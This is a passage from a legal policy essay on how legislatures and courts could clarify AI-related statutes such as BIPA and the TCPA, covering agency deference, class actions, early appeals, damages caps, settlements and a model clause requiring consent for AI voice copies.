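McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson shows how an agency's interpretation of a statute can narrow a lawsuit. McLaughlin sued over unsolicited fax advertisements, and the judge certified a class that included people who received faxes through online services. The FCC then decided, for all companies, that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine". The judge followed the FCC and broke up the class, which left 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025).

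The US Supreme Court reversed that result in June 2025, six to three. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. A month later, two federal trial judges reached opposite conclusions on the same day about whether text messages count as phone calls. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) predicts that the ambiguity will continue as more appeals courts rule. According to Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*, the property website Zillow was still arguing in October 2026 that its texts were not phone calls. Judges are also free to reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, although the wording of the statute supports it.

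Legislators can give an agency's answers more weight than the FCC's now have. They can expressly delegate the power to define a term, because courts are more likely to respect a definition the agency writes under that power than its reading of a definition Congress wrote. They can also protect companies that rely on the agency. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a federal consumer credit law, a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith owes no damages even if a court later rejects it. The responsible agency also publishes model forms, and a lender that uses them properly has complied. An agency could do the same for the notice that a chatbot is not human.

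Such an agency costs money, companies will lobby it, and a new administration may reverse its definitions. When the agency makes a mistake in a company's favour, people harmed before the mistake is corrected lose their damages.

### Ferrero's test for face data

BIPA has no agency to define its terms, so Ferrero proposes that courts clarify them with a two-step test. A court would first ask whether a scan can identify a particular person, as the Ninth Circuit did in Zellmer. It would then apply her rule that it is enough if any company can make the identification.

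She applies the test to two recent suits. In Perry v. Omnitracs, truck drivers complained about cameras that watched for drowsiness, phone use and unfastened seat belts. The drivers dropped the case, but Ferrero thinks they should have lost because the software seemed to detect what a driver was doing, not who was driving. In Pierce v. Photobucket, the plaintiffs say a photo-sharing site sold scans of their faces for AI training. Some of them never had an account. Ferrero would apply BIPA to their scans too, because the buyers could use the scans to recognise them even if Photobucket could not.

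One objection is that the test could make a long chain of companies liable, including a cloud provider that unknowingly stores the scans. Ferrero answers that BIPA's fixed damages require at least negligence, and that judges can reduce an award. But plaintiffs generally do not have to allege negligence in their complaint, so the cloud provider might face years of litigation before the negligence requirement helped it.

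The test would separate driver monitoring from face recognition more clearly than current rulings do. However, its results could change as software improves, because measurements that cannot identify a driver today might do so in five years. A legislature that adopted the test should therefore specify that it depends on the methods available when the company collected the data.

### Duties that suit a class action

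AI can make class actions easier, as when one hiring program screens every applicant, but it can also make them harder. Suppose a brokerage replaces its printed list of funds with a chatbot that steers customers towards the funds that earn the brokerage the most. Every conversation is different, and a customer who asks twice may get different advice. A judge might decide the claims have too little in common for a class action, and few customers could afford to sue alone.

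Legislators can reduce this problem by attaching the duty to an earlier decision that affects everyone. For example, they could forbid brokerages from offering a chatbot they designed or tuned to favour their own profits. Customers could then rely on the same evidence of the design, whatever the chatbot told each of them. Similarly, authors can more easily sue as a class over the copying of their books for AI training than over a chatbot's replies, because they mainly have to show that their books were in the dataset.

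Legislators can also make the use of a forbidden system a violation in itself, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove what it did to them. Massachusetts takes this approach to lie detector tests for job applicants. As with paying every applicant whom a biased program scored, a company may then pay people it did not harm. A duty that arises earlier may also make a developer pay for a system that its customer set up badly.

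### Getting an appeals court to rule sooner

Courts still have to apply even a clear definition. An interlocutory appeal, like the one in Clay, can produce a binding answer before the parties have spent years on evidence. In federal court, the trial judge normally has to agree that the legal question is open to real dispute and that an early answer could shorten the case. Even then, the appeals court can refuse to hear the appeal.

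A legislature could instead give both sides a right to appeal immediately on the meaning of a key term. Congress gave companies a similar right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to enforce an arbitration clause. The new right would let companies appeal as early as plaintiffs now can under BIPA. It would also add a year or more to many cases, and companies with weak arguments would use it to delay. Limiting the right to terms that no appeals court has interpreted would reduce these delays.

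State legislators cannot create a right of appeal in federal court, where companies can move most large class actions. A better option there is for the federal court to certify a question, which means asking the state's highest court what a state law means. The Seventh Circuit did this in Cothron in December 2021 and got an answer 14 months later. But the Illinois Supreme Court accepts such questions only from the Seventh Circuit and the US Supreme Court, so the Ninth Circuit could not have asked it about Meta's face signatures in Zellmer. Oregon and Washington also accept questions from federal trial judges, which could help clarify their new chatbot laws. The Illinois Supreme Court could change its rule with little effort, but it could still answer only questions of law, not factual questions such as what Apple's templates can reveal about a person.

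A company can also sue for a declaration that its conduct is lawful. Companies accused of infringing a patent often do this because the patent's owner is the obvious party to sue. Sony had no single opponent to sue when it kept its robot dog out of Illinois. Anyone in the state who encountered the dog might have sued, and a ruling against one resident would not have bound the others. A legislature could let companies bring these suits against the attorney general and protect those that win from damages for the conduct they described in the suit. This would work only if the attorney general had enough staff to check the descriptions.

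Public money can pay for a test case. In June 2020 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sued eight insurers to find out whether their policies covered businesses closed by the pandemic. The parties agreed on the basic facts and used 21 sample policies. The UK Supreme Court ruled seven months later, on questions that affected an estimated 370,000 policyholders. An American regulator and a few software companies could bring a similar case using sample facial landmarks, face templates and voice data. Public funding would help because no single company gains enough from a precedent to pay for it. But the companies would have to cooperate, and the British insurers had a strong reason to do so because the authority regulated them.

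### Changing how much is at stake

Lower damages make a trial less risky for the company, but they also make the case less attractive to the lawyers who would bring it. Suppose 10,000 users of an app have the same claim and an even chance of winning. Their lawyers would have to spend $600,000 on a trial and appeal, and would receive a third of any award. The company is worth $8 million and cannot pay more.

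| Sum per user | Total award | Lawyers' expected fee | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 million | $1.33 million | The lawyers sue, and the company cannot risk a trial |
| $500 | $5 million | $833,000 | The lawyers sue, and the company could survive losing |
| $100 | $1 million | $167,000 | Nobody sues |

The lawyers break even at $360 per user, and the company would fail above $800. With only 1,000 users, the lawyers would need $3,600 per user to break even, so no single amount per user works for classes of every size. Even at $500, the two sides may settle because they agree about the odds of winning. An award the company can survive removes one reason to settle, but it doesn't give either side a reason to spend money on getting a precedent.

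Making a losing company pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, as BIPA allows, helps with small claims. But lawyers who win half their cases need twice their usual fee for each win to cover the cases they lose. Since 1992 the US Supreme Court has barred judges from increasing fees for the risk of losing under the usual federal fee laws. California courts can do so under state law, and other legislatures could allow it.

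Another option is to cap the total for a class. The Truth in Lending Act originally guaranteed each borrower at least $100. In 1972 a federal judge refused to certify a class of 130,000 credit card holders because the bank would have owed at least $13 million for what he considered a technical breach. Congress then capped the fixed damages for a class, now at $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The cap protects small lenders, but a large bank that misinformed 10 million customers would owe at most 10 cents each, apart from any actual losses. The TCPA has no cap. Goldberg and Hansen cite a $267 million award against the debt collector Rash Curtis that ended in a $75.6 million settlement.

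BIPA and the TCPA both set higher damages for worse conduct. A fault requirement can also protect a company that made a reasonable guess about an unclear law. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the insurer Safeco had misread part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but not recklessly, because the text was unclear and no appeals court or agency had given useful guidance. Safeco therefore did not owe the act's fixed damages. The decision gave other insurers a rule without imposing heavy damages on Safeco.

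This may be the most useful precedent for AI, where many companies will be the first to face a particular legal question. Its weakness is that a judge can find a company's reading of the law reasonable without deciding whether it was right. Legislators could prevent this by requiring judges to interpret the law before they excuse anyone. They would also have to provide for paying lawyers who win such a ruling, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to bring the first case.

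Ferrero relies partly on judges' discretion over damages. Such discretion is less useful for clarifying duties, because neither side can predict the award unless the statute lists what a judge should consider.

Some laws give a company time to correct a violation before anyone can claim statutory damages. California's privacy law allows 30 days for certain data security failures, although a 2020 ballot measure specified that improving security after a leak does not cure it. According to Goldberg and Hansen, California's attorney general found that his office's correction notices helped distinguish companies acting in good faith from those that needed a penalty. But when a company corrects the problem, the dispute ends before a court interprets the law.

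A safe harbour protects a company that follows a recognised standard. Since 2018 Ohio has let companies defend some data-breach suits by showing they followed an established cybersecurity framework. Such a framework makes a vague duty such as reasonable care much easier to check. Goldberg and Hansen want compliance with AI laws to be a complete defence, rather than a presumption that someone can rebut. That would give companies more certainty, but whoever writes the standard would have to make the hard decision about which precautions are enough. Companies that help write a new standard for chatbots may choose precautions they already take. Approving each standard for only a few years would force officials to reconsider it.

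### Settlements that other companies can learn from

Since 2005, companies settling a class action in federal court have had to notify federal and state officials, and the judge cannot give final approval until 90 days after that notice. Officials can use that time to object, as a group of states did in the Clearview case, but the notice law gives them no new power to stop a settlement.

California goes further under Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. Private plaintiffs must notify the attorney general 60 days before suing and must report their settlements, which the attorney general publishes. Before approving most settlements, the judge must find that any agreed warning complies with the law and that the lawyers' fees are reasonable. The attorney general can take part in the approval hearing. Many settlements specify how much of a chemical a product may contain,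 so other manufacturers can see what one plaintiff accepted. But the law also leads companies to put warnings on products that pose little risk, because a warning is cheaper than a lawsuit. AI notices could multiply in the same way.

Legislators could require settlements in AI cases to describe what the software did, what data it produced, who could access the data and what the company will change. Companies may object that these descriptions would reveal trade secrets, but a general description would usually be enough. A public register of complaints and outcomes would replace the incomplete counts that groups with a stake in the law now publish about BIPA.

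None of this produces a ruling. Getting one would require letting the attorney general continue a case after the private parties had agreed on payment. The federal False Claims Act already lets the government take over private suits about fraud against it. Attorneys general would probably use this power rarely, but one well-chosen case on face templates could help other companies more than dozens of settlements.

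### A model clause on copied voices

The following clause combines several of these options for a single duty: to get consent before using AI to copy someone's voice.

1. A company may not use recordings of a living person to make a voice copy unless that person has first agreed in writing or in a recording. Agreement from a customer who supplies the recordings is not enough.
2. A voice copy is computer-generated speech that a listener who knows the person would probably mistake for that person. A company makes the copy if its software generates it, wherever the software runs.
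3. A state resident whose voice a company copies in breach of this section may sue within three years of discovering the copy, without showing any other loss. The resident may recover from each company, once, the greater of the actual loss and a fixed sum. The fixed sum is $1,000, or $5,000 if the company knew it had no agreement. A company that loses must stop and must pay reasonable legal costs.
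4. The fixed sums in a class action may not exceed $1 million or 5 percent of the company's revenue in the previous year, whichever is greater.
5. A company owes no fixed sum if it followed a rule of the attorney general, or a reasonable reading of words that no appeals court had interpreted. The court must first decide what the words mean, and a resident who wins that decision recovers legal costs.
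6. Either side may appeal immediately from the first ruling in a case on the meaning of this section. The state's highest court may answer questions about it from any federal court.
7. Before a court approves a class settlement, the parties must publish what the product did and what the company will change, and give the attorney general 90 days to object. The attorney general may continue the case to obtain a ruling on the meaning of this section.

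The table tests the clause against the main problems that arose under BIPA.

| Problem under BIPA | How the clause deals with it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms did not fit new software | It defines a copy by what listeners hear | Listeners may disagree |
| One person could claim for every scan | Each person recovers once from each company | Several companies may contribute to one copy |
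| No deadline for suing | Three years from discovery | The parties may dispute when discovery happened |
| Unclear whether a plaintiff must show a loss | No other loss is necessary | Federal courts still require a concrete injury |
| Unclear who controls data on a customer's device | The company whose software makes the copy is responsible | It may be unable to see how customers use the software |
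| Awards large enough to ruin a company | A cap on the fixed sums for a class | $1 million could still close a small company |
| Settlements before a ruling | Early appeals, and a case the attorney general can continue | The right to appeal applies only in state court |

Suppose a user uploads recordings of a colleague to an app, ticks a box promising that the colleague agreed, and makes 300 fake clips of her. Under the clause, the company that runs the app has broken the law because it needed her own agreement. It owes her $1,000 for all 300 clips together, or $5,000 if it knew that she had not agreed. A court could decide this without knowing how the app works.

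A harder case would resemble the 2024 dispute in which the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actress, and withdrew it. The clause covers only copies made from a person's own recordings, so an actress whose voice naturally resembles a star's could still work. But a star who suspected a company of using her recordings would need evidence from inside the company, and the case could take as long as the disputes over face templates.

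The rule on where the software runs would also burden developers who let anyone download their voice models. They cannot collect consent from people whose voices strangers later copy, so they might have to stop releasing the models in that state. Legislators could exempt downloadable models, but then people would use them to make the copies that the clause is meant to prevent. Even with a clear definition, the clause could also face a free-speech challenge over a realistic imitation of a politician made as satire.
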